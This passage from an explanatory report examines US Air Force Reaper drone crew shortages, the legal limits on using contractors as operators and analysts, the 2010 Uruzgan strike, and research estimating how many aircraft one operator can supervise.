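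The school had lost the gains it made in 2017, and it had too few authorized posts. The Air Force had calculated the number of posts from a 2009 course that lasted 49 days, but by July 2019 the course took 83 days. Even with every active-duty post filled, the instructors could have taught only 47 percent of it. They were teaching 27 percent, contractors taught 53 percent, and the remaining 20 percent was not taught. Vacancies would account for most of the instructors' shortfall, since filling only two-thirds of the posts would reduce the 47 percent to about 31. Inexperience may explain the rest. Of 25 instructors due to arrive for the 2019–20 session, 17 had never been an instructor or evaluator in a squadron and needed more training before they could teach some classes.

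In June 2019 the commander responsible for the school suspended about 15 percent of the syllabus until October 2020 at the earliest. A shorter course sends more people to the squadrons and improves the staffing figures, but each new pilot or sensor operator has had less practice before supervising a weapon. An assessment of a force's strength should therefore consider how long the training course was in the year its crews qualified.

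GAO wanted the Air Force to combine recruitment and retention in one measure and compare it each year with the number of people the dwell policy would require. The Air Force partly agreed, saying that it already monitored both and that its usual retention statistics would become useful as the specialist career field matured. Those statistics required about 20 years of data, and the field had existed only since 2010.

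### Demand, culture or planning

Air Force leaders blamed demand for the crew shortage. Gen. Herbert Carlisle, who ran Air Combat Command, told senators in March 2016 that the Predator and Reaper force was "a victim of its own success". Hebert took a similar view and argued that commanders would have to go without some patrols while the force recovered.

Others blamed the service's priorities. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates complained that getting more surveillance aircraft into the war was "like pulling teeth" because people were stuck in old habits. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, told The Washington Times (2020) that the Air Force had had plenty of time to fix the shortage and had chosen not to. In his view, its leaders cared more about dominating the skies than about the Reapers' counterterrorism work.

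Demand explains the start of the shortage well, when patrols nearly doubled in seven years. It explains the years after 2015 less well, when the Air Force had reduced the number of lines its crews flew but the gap for pilots barely changed. The career structure gives some support to Scharre's argument. The Air Force activated its first Predator squadron in 1995 but did not create a career field for the pilots until 2010. Staff posts help officers reach senior rank, and in fiscal 2018 the Air Force had 83 for RPA pilots and 330 for fighter pilots.

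Yet the Air Force did give RPAs higher priority on paper, raising its requirement for RPA pilots by 76 percent between fiscal 2013 and 2018 while its requirement for fighter pilots stayed about the same. Pilots of crewed aircraft, combat system officers and air battle managers were also below strength at the end of fiscal 2019, so neglect of drones can't fully explain the shortage of RPA crews.

Poor planning is the best-documented cause of what went wrong after 2015. The Air Force used a crew ratio from 2008 for seven years and a course length from 2009 for at least ten, and it set a date for the dwell policy without a way to track progress toward it. Scharre could reply that a service that valued the mission would have updated those numbers sooner, and the evidence doesn't rule that out. Planning is also the easiest cause for someone staffing a similar force to check, because each requirement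 has a date and a list of tasks to compare with the current job.

### Staffing since 2020

On October 1, 2020, the 20th Attack Squadron became the first Reaper squadron to leave combat for a planned break. In *Changing the MQ-9 Employment Paradigm*, Monroe and Daniel described a 60-day period in which it would practice missions it had rarely had time for, such as combat search and rescue and attacks on ships. All the active-duty combat squadrons were to take a turn.

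In May 2024 Air Force officials told GAO that they now had enough RPA personnel because retention was high, and enough instructors because the number of crews needing training had changed. GAO's update includes no head count to support either statement, and GAO's figures from September 2019 appear to be the latest detailed public count. The Air Force had finished a new study of its instructor posts in March 2021 but had not applied it. GAO was still monitoring the dwell policy.

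The Air Force seems to have missed its 2024 date for the dwell policy. It formed the wing it needed at Shaw on September 18, 2025, almost a year after fiscal 2024 ended. Barrow, in *25th Attack Wing becomes ACC's newest wing*, reported that the change would let crews spend six months in combat and six months resting, training and certifying. This schedule matches the deployment cycle the Air Force had introduced servicewide, which GAO said all fighter squadrons were using by October 2023. Col. Brad Howell, the wing's commander, said the effort was "about 10 years in the making".

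The new wing brought no additional people. It has more than 2,000 people and six flying squadrons. If the squadrons alternate six months in combat with six months off, three would be in combat at a time. If each covers five lines, as a typical squadron did in 2016, the wing can sustain about 15. Guard and special operations crews fly others. The Air Force may have found time for its crews to rest mainly because it needed fewer patrols than in 2015.

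One of the six squadrons used to teach crews to take off and land by direct radio link, until automatic take-off and landing made the course unnecessary. According to O'Shea's *11th ATKS officially becomes part of 25th ATKW*, the squadron entered combat in October 2025 after 18 weeks of preparation. It drew experienced people from other squadrons in Nevada, South Carolina, Missouri and South Dakota. The Air Force thus gained a combat squadron without recruiting one, but the squadrons that supplied those people had to replace them or manage without them.

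The war with Iran began on February 28, 2026. Anews' *US airmen faced 1,200 alert conditions during Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports more than 38 days of combat missions in the main campaign, and strikes continued afterwards under other names. Military Times' *Air Force dubs MQ-9 the ‘MVP’ of Epic Fury* (2026) reports that Air Force leaders called the Reaper perhaps the campaign's most valuable aircraft. By August, Business Today's *Pentagon faces $1.3 billion blow* put Reaper losses at 45 aircraft. Aircraft may now be scarcer than crews, which would raise the number of crews per line even without new hiring.

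There is little evidence about the crews. EIN Presswire's *Reaper Smoke 2026 draws dozens of total and joint force RPA crews* (2026) quoted a sensor operator from Holloman at a Reaper competition in Nevada in mid-April, who said that many of them were working round-the-clock operations, which could be "very draining on the psyche". About 200 people attended, so the squadrons could still spare some people for three days, about a week after the main campaign. Public accounts don't show whether squadrons in their six months of rest stayed out of the fighting.

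The clearest sign of strain is among the people who maintain the control stations. DVIDS's *25th ACMS Shifts to 24/7 Combat Support* (2026) describes a squadron of about 120 that moved from supporting training to supporting combat day and night. It had too few qualified inspectors, so the group commander signed waivers that let senior airmen certify a cockpit as safe, a job that sergeants normally do. The squadron's production superintendent praised these airmen, and they may well be good at the job. But the waivers let the squadron keep working without finding more qualified inspectors, and a head count would not have shown the shortage.

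## Using contractors as operators and analysts

A commander who cannot fill a post with an airman may be able to hire a contractor instead. Early in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the Air Force took the Global Hawk into combat before it was ready to run the aircraft alone, and company employees made up most of the teams deployed to maintain and operate it. US rules allow contractors to do much of the work that supports a patrol but forbid them to take part in combat. The rules are harder to apply to posts close to a strike whose holders neither order it nor carry it out.

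HuffPost's *Contractors Privatizing the Drones* drew attention to "Drone-Sourcing?", a law journal article by Capt. Keric Clanahan. It examines how the Air Force's use of contractors on drones fits the rule on "inherently governmental functions", work that only public employees may do. A commander has to apply that rule to each job separately.

### Which posts a company can fill

| Post | Open to a company? | Main condition |
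|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | Yes | Government staff can check the work and keep aircraft flying if the company fails |
| Launch and recovery crews | Yes | The crew does not use the weapons |
| Crews on surveillance flights | Yes | A military crew carries out any attack |
| Video and signals analysts | Yes, as advisers | An official can weigh and reject their advice |
| Crews that fire weapons | No | This is combat |
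| Commanders who approve strikes | No | This is command of military forces |

CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* found company employees in most of the posts open to contractors. The pilots who launched and landed aircraft near the war zones often worked for firms such as General Atomics, and most were former Air Force drone pilots on much higher pay. Contract technicians worked beside military ones on the satellite links. Other companies supplied video analysts and people who located phones. A Canadian firm, CAE, had a $100 million contract to train 1,500 pilots. CorpWatch found no contractors among the controllers who request strikes or the lawyers who check them against the rules of engagement.

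In the staffing chart in The Guardian, posts open to companies account for 127 of the 212 people in a patrol. These are the 77 maintainers, eight launch and recovery crew members, 30 video analysts and 12 signals specialists. The 20 pilots and sensor operators in mission control, whom the Air Force found hardest to replace, must be military personnel if the aircraft is going to fire.

Contracting can therefore relieve a shortage of strike crews only indirectly, by freeing military crews from other flying. Sixty patrols with four launch pilots each would need 240 pilots, close to the Air Force's shortage of 260 active-duty pilots in August 2015. Contracting out launches would have freed fewer than 240, because one launch team can serve several patrols and contractors already held some of the posts. It would free even fewer now that mission crews can take off and land by satellite. A commander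 who wants to free pilots today would have to contract out surveillance flights, whose crews are much closer to involvement in a possible attack.

In 2015 the Pentagon chose surveillance flights as work for contractors. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that December that contractors would fly about ten patrols for US Special Operations Command, while the Army flew 16 with its own Gray Eagles. With the Air Force's 60, that made 86 patrols, and contractors would fly about one in nine. At ten crews per patrol, they needed about 100 pilots and 100 sensor operators. These plans are more than ten years old and were made when the Predator was still flying, so they are a poor guide to the number of contract crews now.

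Contract analysts are harder to count because they work inside military teams. Truthout's *Reaping the Rewards*, a republished investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, identified ten companies at the center of US surveillance and targeting. It drew on procurement records, contracts, interviews and analysts' résumés from job sites. An Air Force official told the Bureau that the service was considering more contractors because it was struggling with nearly half a million hours of video a year from drones and other aircraft. That is equivalent to about 57 cameras running day and night, which would require about 1,700 analysts at The Guardian's figure of 30 per patrol.

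### The test for inherently governmental work

The general test is in *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), issued by the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, the part of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that sets contracting policy for federal agencies. The office mistakenly addressed the letter only to civilian agencies, and OMB clarified in *Management and Budget Office February 13, 2012* (2012) that it also covers the Defense Department.

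A function is inherently governmental if it is "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. An agency first checks a list of examples, which includes combat, the command of military forces, and the direction and control of intelligence operations, and it may not contract out anything listed. It applies two tests to other work, and if the work meets either one, federal employees must do it.

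One test concerns the nature of the work. Acts that use the sovereign power of the state, such as arresting a person, are reserved for government personnel no matter how little choice the person doing them has. The other test concerns discretion. Work is also reserved if the person doing it commits the government to one course of action when others were possible, unless existing rules or orders both limit the acceptable choices and put them under meaningful oversight.

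A contractor may still use judgment, give advice and recommend an action, as long as an official can override it. A video analyst who reports two children beside a truck is giving advice, so the post normally passes both tests. It fails when the contractor's role becomes so large, or the advice so close to the final decision, that the official no longer really decides. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy tells agencies to consider whether time pressure or conditions on the ground would prevent an official from managing the contractor or withholding approval. If so, the agency may be able to keep control only by using government staff.

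This is the hardest condition for contract analysis to meet. During hours of quiet watching, an officer can ask the analyst to look again or get a second opinion. In the last minutes before a strike, there may be no time to replay the video, and the officer may have only the analyst's description. A contract that is proper during routine watching can therefore become doubtful just before a strike.

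The office considered reserving more work for the government. About 30,000 people sent it a form letter asking it, among other things, to reserve all intelligence activities and the maintenance and repair of weapons. The final list added combat and some related security work, but neither of those categories.

The Pentagon applies the test through Defense Department Instruction 1100.22 (Department of Defense, 2017), which sorts its posts into military, civilian and contract work. The instruction reserves combat for the military, regardless of where the people doing it are located, and lists operators of uncrewed aircraft as an example, alongside bomber and missile crews. It allows contractors to give technical advice on weapons and provide support that involves no discretion, but this exception does not cover firing a weapon, even from Nevada.

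The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 7*, which rewrote the department's contracting rules effective February 1, 2026, still requires officials to use the instruction when they determine in writing that a company may do the work.

A shortage of airmen does not relax the limits on what work contractors may do. Agencies have to consider whether limits on posts or money are stopping them from using federal employees for reserved work, and act on any shortfall. When they do use contractors, the government needs enough trained people to judge what the company produces. Closer supervision can break federal rules, which generally bar agencies from directing a company's employees as if they were federal employees, except where a law allows it. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy advises against signing an analysis contract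 that would need that much direction to stay under control.

### When a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities

The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects civilians, including civilian contractors, from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts this principle. The protocol does not define direct participation.

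In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that an act counts as direct participation in hostilities if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to harm one side's military operations or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or property. The harm must follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part. The act must also be meant to support one side against the other. An act can meet these conditions at any distance from the battlefield.

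A contractor who fired a missile would clearly meet all three conditions. The Red Cross also counts analyzing tactical intelligence and sending it to attacking forces as direct participation, along with loading bombs onto an aircraft for a particular attack. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual treats relaying information used to direct an airstrike the same way. General repair work, or teaching pilots at a school in New Mexico, would normally not count.

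A video analyst can therefore pass the contracting test, because an officer makes the decision, and still take a direct part in the attack under the law of war. The same may be true of a launch contractor who arms an aircraft for a planned strike. That doesn't make the contract illegal. In the US view, direct participation does not itself violate the law of war, but the civilian becomes a lawful target while participating and lacks a soldier's immunity from prosecution for ordinary acts of war.

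Lawfare's *Contractors in the “Kill Chain”?* discusses an argument that reduces the risk for people who fly. The Third Geneva Convention gives prisoner-of-war status to captured civilian members of military aircraft crews, and the legal commentator Henderson considered how that applies to Air Force civilians who pilot drones. Prisoner status governs how a captor must treat them, but it doesn't give them a soldier's immunity from prosecution for having fired. The protection is of little practical use to an analyst in Florida, whom no enemy is likely to capture, but it matters for a contractor at an airfield within reach of the fighting.

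### The Uruzgan strike

On February 21, 2010, US helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, in central Afghanistan, and killed civilians whom Americans had been watching for more than three hours. Maj. Gen. Timothy McHale, who led the US Army investigation, reported up to 23 dead and 12 wounded, although a later US count put the dead at 15 or 16. David Cloud of the Los Angeles Times later reconstructed the morning from the Predator crew's transcript. The strike came about 19 months before the policy letter, when the government was still rewriting its rules on contractors.

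A US special forces team landed before dawn near a village called Khod and picked up talk of Taliban fighters gathering to attack. So when the crew of an AC-130 gunship noticed vehicles on the road, everyone had reason to see them as reinforcements. A Predator flown from Creech Air Force Base followed the vehicles, and a team of screeners at Hurlburt Field in Florida watched its video. The lead screener worked for a contractor, SAIC, and oversaw other analysts, which McHale learned only when he questioned her.

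The screeners in Florida had no direct line to the captain who commanded the team on the ground and who alone could order the strike. They typed their observations to the Predator crew's intelligence coordinator, who passed them to the pilot. The pilot radioed the team's air controller, who told the captain.

Early on, the screeners reported at least one child near a vehicle. The Predator crew disputed it and complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. When the passengers stopped to pray, the crew took it as a sign that they were Taliban. The pilot later passed on a report of possible children. The controller asked how old they were, the crew suggested they were closer to their teens, and the controller replied that a boy of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous. By the time of the strike, the captain believed the convoy carried about 20 men of fighting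 age.

The vehicles then turned away from the soldiers. The Americans took this as an attempt to get around them rather than a sign that the travelers had no interest in them. The captain approved the attack, and Kiowa helicopters fired missiles at the convoy. The crews stopped firing when they saw women among the survivors.

McHale found that the captain had not understood who was in the vehicles or where they were going, for two reasons. The Predator crew reported inaccurately and unprofessionally, and ignored or played down anything that suggested the convoy was not an attacking force. The command posts responsible for the team, which had staff to analyze the situation, failed to tell the captain that the evidence pointed away from a threat. Gen. Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and allied forces in Afghanistan, disciplined six officers there and asked the Air Force to look into the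 Predator crew.

The many people watching did not form independent judgments, because the crew and the screeners saw the same video and most of those involved had heard the same warning about the Taliban. The screeners in Florida could get a doubt to the captain only if the Predator crew believed it and repeated it in full. Nobody outside the crew was assigned to compare the screeners' messages with what the pilot was saying on the radio. Adding observers would probably not have saved the convoy, because another screener would have sent messages to the same coordinator.

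The contractor's team was right about the children, and military personnel discounted its reports, so the case is not a simple argument against using contractors. But the screeners did not identify the women on board before the attack, and their descriptions left the children's ages unclear. Applying the policy letter's discretion test would not have revealed the problem, because military personnel remained free to reject the contractor's advice and made the worse judgment when they did.

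### Arguments over contract crews and analysts

Speed is the strongest argument for contracting. A company can hire people who already know the aircraft, while a new airman needs months of training. Deborah Lee James, then the Air Force secretary, said in a May 2015 Air Force statement that reservists and contractors would let the service put people back into its training system. If a contract crew covers a surveillance patrol for a year, the airmen who would have flown it can work as instructors.

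However, the companies hire mainly from the force they are relieving. Hiring a pilot who had already decided to leave keeps a skill that the government would have lost, but if higher pay persuades a serving pilot to resign, the government pays more for the same person and loses a future instructor. The benefit depends on how many of the contractor's staff would have left anyway, so a commander can ask when they left the service before signing the contract.

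Experience and continuity are better reasons to use contractors as analysts than as pilots. A contract analyst may watch the same region for years while airmen rotate through, and so learn what ordinary traffic there looks like. But the company's employees hold this knowledge, and the military can lose it when another bidder wins the contract. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy requires an agency to be able to continue work that a mission depends on if the contractor defaults, using its own people, another contractor or both.

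The cost of using contractors is disputed. In *Who Flies the Pentagon's Drones?*, the American Federation of Government Employees accused the Air Force of using expensive contractors for surveillance flights although the Pentagon had told Congress that its civilian employees were more cost-effective. The union represents those employees and gains members if they get the work, but it is right that commanders can also consider government civilians, who may do many reserved jobs outside combat. It suspected that a cap on civilian posts had pushed the Air Force towards companies. Contractors may still be cheaper for a surge of a year or two, because the government can let a contract end.

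Critics of contracting worry most about accountability. The policy letter warns that contractors may have interests other than the public's, and that the controls managers have over federal employees may not extend to them. A general can reprimand an officer, but the usual remedies against a company's analyst are removal from the job and action under the contract. Military discipline did not make the Uruzgan crew report accurately, as supporters of contracting can point out, but it also serves to assign responsibility afterwards. McHale's surprise at finding a contractor in charge of the screeners suggests that the command had not thought about her responsibility.

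Incentives could distort contract analysts' advice. A company that wants its contract renewed has a reason to keep its customer happy, and its analysts may hesitate to contradict a crew repeatedly. But airmen have careers to protect too, and contract analysts care about the consequences of mistakes. One told the Bureau that "when you mess up, people die." Uruzgan is weak evidence that incentives distort advice, since the screeners did report children to a crew that plainly did not want to hear it.

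The most serious objection is that a contractor's advice can decide a strike even though an officer is formally in charge. Supporters of contracting reply that a military analyst's advice would carry the same weight and that the officer would have no more time to check it. The policy letter calls for government experts who can evaluate the contractor's work independently. Keeping one such reviewer on duty at all hours takes ten people at the ratio the Air Force uses for its crews, so a commander who replaced a patrol's 30 video analysts with contractors would free only about 20 airmen.

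## Estimating how many aircraft one operator can supervise

A force that cannot find enough airmen or contractors to crew its aircraft can ask each operator to handle more of them. To decide how many, a planner usually starts with fan-out, the estimated largest number of vehicles one operator can handle. Researchers working with ground robots devised the calculation, and engineers later applied it to aircraft, partly with staffing in mind. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* described armed forces that wanted to reduce manning by having one operator control several vehicles, instead of the usual several operators for one vehicle.

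### The basic calculation

Fan-out, the number of aircraft one operator can supervise, depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long an operator can leave an aircraft alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore that performance, including working out what is wrong, choosing a response and sending the command.

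Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

While one aircraft flies unattended, the operator can attend to others in turn, and their number is neglect time divided by interaction time. Adding one for the aircraft the operator has just left gives the total.

If an aircraft in transit on autopilot can fly alone for 20 minutes and then needs a two-minute check, the operator can check ten others in those 20 minutes and so supervise 11 in total. An aircraft watching a house may need a minute of attention after every minute alone, so one operator can handle two. In the minutes before a strike, the operator cannot look away and can handle only one. These times are only examples, and a squadron should measure its own for each kind of work.

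The number of aircraft one operator can supervise depends heavily on what performance the planner considers acceptable. An operator who alternates between two houses, a minute at each, would, one time in three, completely miss someone who takes 20 seconds to cross a courtyard, although the analysis cell might still notice. A planner who can accept that risk may assign two houses to each operator. If the task is to see everyone who enters, neglect time is close to zero and the operator can watch only one house.

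### Why the formula gives an upper limit

An operator at the fan-out limit of 11 aircraft in transit spends all of every 22-minute cycle attending to them, which leaves no time for a radio call or a change in the weather. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cited several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Staying within 70 percent would reduce the limit from 11 aircraft to seven.

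The basic formula also assumes that the operator notices every problem at once and can always deal with it immediately. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added the time an aircraft spends waiting for attention:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An aircraft may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. The table applies both adjustments to the three examples. The last column assumes that each aircraft waits as long as the operator then spends on it.

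| Work | Neglect time | Interaction time | Basic fan-out | With the operator busy 70% of the time | With waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | 20 minutes | 2 minutes | 11 | 7.7 | 6 |
| Watching a house | 1 minute | 1 minute | 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Minutes before a strike | 0 | Continuous | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |

Nobody can supervise half an aircraft, so the planner has to round down. Either adjustment reduces the operator watching two houses to one.

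The strike example shows a flaw in the formula, which always adds one and so can never give less than one aircraft per operator, however much work that aircraft requires. The 70 percent limit gives 0.7, which means that the work needs more than one person. This is consistent with the Air Force's rule that a second person must be present throughout a Reaper attack.

Cummings and Mitchell intended even the corrected formula as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many aircraft a particular person could control. It assumes identical aircraft doing unrelated tasks. Operators also lose time when they switch between aircraft, and they may not know enough about the situation when they take over from automation.

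To measure the waiting, the two researchers had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft attacking enemy air defenses. The aircraft followed planned routes, and the participants revised the plan when threats or targets changed. Each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven such changes and one with 13. Three people were assigned to each of four displays. The simplest display was a table of text, and the most automated one armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

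Including waiting times reduced the estimated capacity by 36 percent with the most automated display and by up to 67 percent with the others. Most of the loss came from problems that participants had not noticed. Waiting caused by these problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for aircraft waiting in a queue. Some participants forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling, and others let one fly into a threat area.

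Users of one display that recommended ways to avoid busy periods did badly when the plan changed often. They kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. Planners therefore have to test a decision aid with the people who will use it before assuming that it will raise capacity.

The exact percentages are weak evidence for how to staff a Reaper squadron. Each display had only three users, none of whom had operated uncrewed aircraft on real missions, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. But unnoticed problems matter to any force considering more aircraft per operator, because a faster way of sending commands doesn't help when the operator has forgotten an aircraft.

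Automatic firing saves interaction time because the operator no longer has to order an attack, only to stop one that is about to happen. A planner can therefore raise the calculated number of aircraft per operator by moving the human from in the loop to on the loop. The estimates before and after this change describe different kinds of supervision, even if a staffing proposal lists both as "one operator".

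### Counting the people a group of aircraft needs

Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who studied rescue robots, started from the vehicles and asked how many people they need. Their "safe human-robot ratio" is:

People = vehicles + payloads + 1

One argument is that someone controlling a vehicle in a difficult place cannot also give full attention to what its camera shows, so each vehicle needs one person and each payload, such as a camera, needs another. This estimate adds one more person to look after the safety of the whole team.

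For one Reaper with one camera, the formula gives three people, the same number as a crew of a pilot, a sensor operator and a mission intelligence coordinator, although the coordinator is not a safety officer. Four Reapers with one camera each would need nine people. That would reduce the number of people per aircraft only from 3 to 2.25, because the aircraft would share only the safety officer.

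Fan-out and Murphy and Burke's rule differ most in transit, when eleven aircraft would need one operator by the basic fan-out formula and 23 people by Murphy and Burke's. The higher number is probably too high, since a Reaper on autopilot does not need a pilot's constant attention and nobody may be using its camera. But treating flying the aircraft and following the target as separate jobs, as Murphy and Burke do, is more realistic during an attack, when both need continuous attention. A planner could use fan-out for the quiet hours and Murphy and Burke's rule to check the crew needed for an attack, but would still have to work out how the extra people would arrive in time.

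### When several aircraft need attention at once

An operator may have enough time on average and still be unable to cope when two aircraft need help at the same time. Suppose each of four aircraft needs the operator's full attention for one minute in every five. Neglect time is four minutes and interaction time is one, so the basic fan-out is five and four aircraft appear to be within the limit.

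If four aircraft each need the operator's full attention 20 percent of the time, and these demands are independent, the chance that none needs it at a given moment is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 percent. The chance that exactly one does is also 41 percent. For the remaining 18 percent of the time, or about 87 minutes of an eight-hour shift, at least two aircraft need the operator's full attention at once.

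| Aircraft per operator | Each needs attention 10% of the time | Each needs attention 20% | Each needs attention 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 3 | 3% | 10% | 22% |
| 4 | 5% | 18% | 35% |
| 6 | 11% | 34% | 58% |

The table shows the share of time when two or more aircraft need attention at once, which understates how often an aircraft has to wait. If each of four aircraft needs attention 20 percent of the time, then when one begins to need it, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one of the other three already does.

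Adding operators helps, and a queueing formula can estimate by how much. Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, used one to find the share of vehicles that need a supervisor and cannot get one immediately. If *a* is the average number needing attention at once and *k* is the number of supervisors, the share is:

(*a*^*k* ÷ *k*!) ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*² ÷ 2! + … + *a*^*k* ÷ *k*!)

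Here *k*! means *k* multiplied by every smaller positive whole number. Four aircraft that each need attention 20 percent of the time give an *a* of 0.8. About 44 percent of requests would then go unanswered at first with one operator, about 15 percent with two and about 4 percent with three. These figures are rough because the formula assumes a steady stream of requests, as from a large fleet. With only four aircraft, two or three operators would do somewhat better.

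Hickert and his co-authors applied the method to self-driving cars merging onto highways. They reconstructed a day's traffic at 1,097 merge points in three California counties and estimated that remote supervision would need over 99 percent fewer people than putting a supervisor in every car. A car usually needs help only briefly, so one supervisor can soon move to another. Sharing supervisors across the counties reduced the estimated number further.

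Armed patrols could pool operators too. Assume again that each aircraft needs attention 20 percent of the time. If two operators each supervise their own four aircraft, at least one of them faces overlapping demands 33 percent of the time. If they share all eight, more than two aircraft need attention at once 20 percent of the time. But an operator who takes over an aircraft from the pool may know nothing about the people under surveillance, and an attack may leave no time to learn.

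The assumption that demands are independent is also optimistic in war. Aircraft supporting the same operation may all need attention when fighting starts, and one storm can affect several. If the four aircraft always needed help together, the operator would face four demands at once for 20 percent of the time. If the demands never overlapped, the operator could deal with each in turn, although the average workload would be 80 percent in both cases. A squadron can stagger routine checks, but it has much less control over when a target appears.

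### Experiments with simulators and robot swarms

Early simulator studies did not produce one dependable limit. In Cummings and Mitchell's review, operators controlled from one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles, at different levels of automation. Operators who had to steer could handle fewer vehicles than those who set goals and changed plans. A planner can use such a result only if the operators' duties in the experiment were similar to those in the squadron.

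Much larger numbers came from a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) program that tested swarms of small ground and air robots at US Army urban training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) concluded that one person could. They measured the workload of two swarm commanders during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commanders wore virtual-reality headsets and assigned group tasks such as surveying a building, while software could choose the robots and plan their routes.

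The researchers estimated workload every five seconds from sensors and a model of visual demand. Of 12,181 usable estimates, covering about 17 hours, 3.2 percent (about half an hour) were in the overload range. The commanders completed their missions, although their estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold.

Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so newly trained operators might do worse. The software that estimated their workload had been trained on a different task, a simulation of supervising a remotely piloted aircraft. For a weapon supervisor, the timing of overload matters more than its total length, because even half a minute of overload could coincide with the decision to fire.

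The ratio of one person to 100 robots also leaves out much of the work. The team planned its missions in advance, and people changed the batteries during the exercise. Another team in the program, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided its people into five roles. The commander set objectives and revised the plan but did not directly command the swarm. The other four roles were operator, health engineer, field operations officer and support staff.

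The robots could also tolerate neglect better than a Reaper. They cost roughly $750 to $3,900 each, and many were expected to go out of action during the exercise. A commander who accepts some losses can leave the robots alone for longer, which raises both neglect time and fan-out. Calculating fan-out for an aircraft carrying Hellfires requires a much stricter standard of acceptable performance.

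Adams also led a study with Wing, a drone-delivery company, which suggested that more aircraft do not necessarily mean more work. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested six of Wing's pilots on the company's simulator. Each pilot completed two one-hour sessions, the first with an average of about 27 or 31 drones in the air, depending on the group, and the second with about 76. During each session, crewed aircraft approached the delivery area and the weather worsened.

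Average workload hardly changed with fleet size. On a scale where 60 means overload, it was 28.5 with 27 drones, 29.4 with 31 and 29.2 with 76. The team's computer model had predicted averages of about 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the largest. The researchers attributed the difference to the model's limitations. This is a good reason not to approve or reject a staffing plan on modeled workload alone.

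Adams and colleagues argued that the number of drones is unlikely to be the main cause of workload when the drones can respond to unexpected events themselves. Wing's pilots mostly watched for other aircraft and checked the weather, and if something went wrong, they could pause all further departures with one decision. Watching the airspace takes similar effort whether 30 or 80 drones are flying through it. The basic fan-out formula doesn't fit this kind of work because it assumes that each drone needs separate attention.

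The study gave weaker evidence that pilots noticed what mattered. They answered more than 92 percent of the awareness questions correctly, but for most of the test the right answer was that nothing needed to change. The worsening weather was the only event that required them to stop operations. In the first session, four of the six pilots gave the wrong answer just over two minutes after the weather changed, because they had not noticed the change or had not acted on it, and three were still wrong after more than five minutes. Their workload was low at the time, so spare time did not guarantee that they would notice.

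Five of the six pilots answered correctly at the first weather check in the session with 76 drones. Practice may explain this, because every pilot did the larger session second. It could also have hidden an increase in workload from the larger fleet. With only six pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Wing also had an interest in the result, since it wants each pilot to supervise more drones.

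A different task produced a lower limit. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional pilots supervised up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots could follow the whole fleet on a three-dimensional map or take manual control of one drone. They kept good awareness with five to 10 drones. With more, they tended to wait for problems and then react.

The two results are compatible because the pilots had different jobs. Checking the airspace is mostly one task shared across all the aircraft, while each building inspection has its own progress and problems to follow. An armed patrol includes both kinds of work. One operator may be able to watch the weather for several aircraft with little extra effort, but each additional target adds another group of people whose behavior someone has to understand. A delivery company's operator-to-vehicle ratio therefore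 applies, at best, to the shared tasks.

### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments tested whether an operator with several aircraft can make a lawful judgment about a target. Cummings and Mitchell's participants supervised attacks, but the software treated the rules of engagement as conditions such as being over the right target at the right time. The researchers measured how long aircraft waited, not whether participants could tell a fighter from a civilian.

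In the DARPA exercise, printed tags stood for hostile people and non-combatants. A robot's camera read a tag and the system looked up what it represented, so the commander didn't have to decide, for example, whether a man beside a road was digging a ditch or burying a bomb. The Wing and building-inspection studies involved no targets.

A useful test would give operators one, two or four aircraft and show them ambiguous video, along with reports that conflict or change. The researchers would record whether the operators noticed civilians, questioned a mistaken report and refused to fire when the evidence was too weak. The one-aircraft results would serve as a baseline, since operators are far from perfect even with one aircraft. The Predator crew at Uruzgan had only one and still misjudged who was in the convoy.

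## Trials of one crew flying several aircraft, 2005 to 2026

The US Air Force first put one pilot in control of several armed drones in 2005, but a standard Reaper crew still flies one aircraft. The table shows the number of aircraft per operator or crew in the main trials and programs, and what has flown so far.

| Trial or program | At the controls | Aircraft | What has flown |
|---|---|---|---|
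| Predator multi-aircraft control, 2005–06 | One pilot, plus a sensor operator for each aircraft | Four | Four over Nevada, then up to three on training flights that doubled as combat missions |
| General Atomics' Multi-Mission Control, 2019 | One pilot | Several, no fixed number | One company demonstration |
| Special Operations Command, 2023 | One pilot and one sensor operator | Three | About 30 minutes of basic maneuvers |
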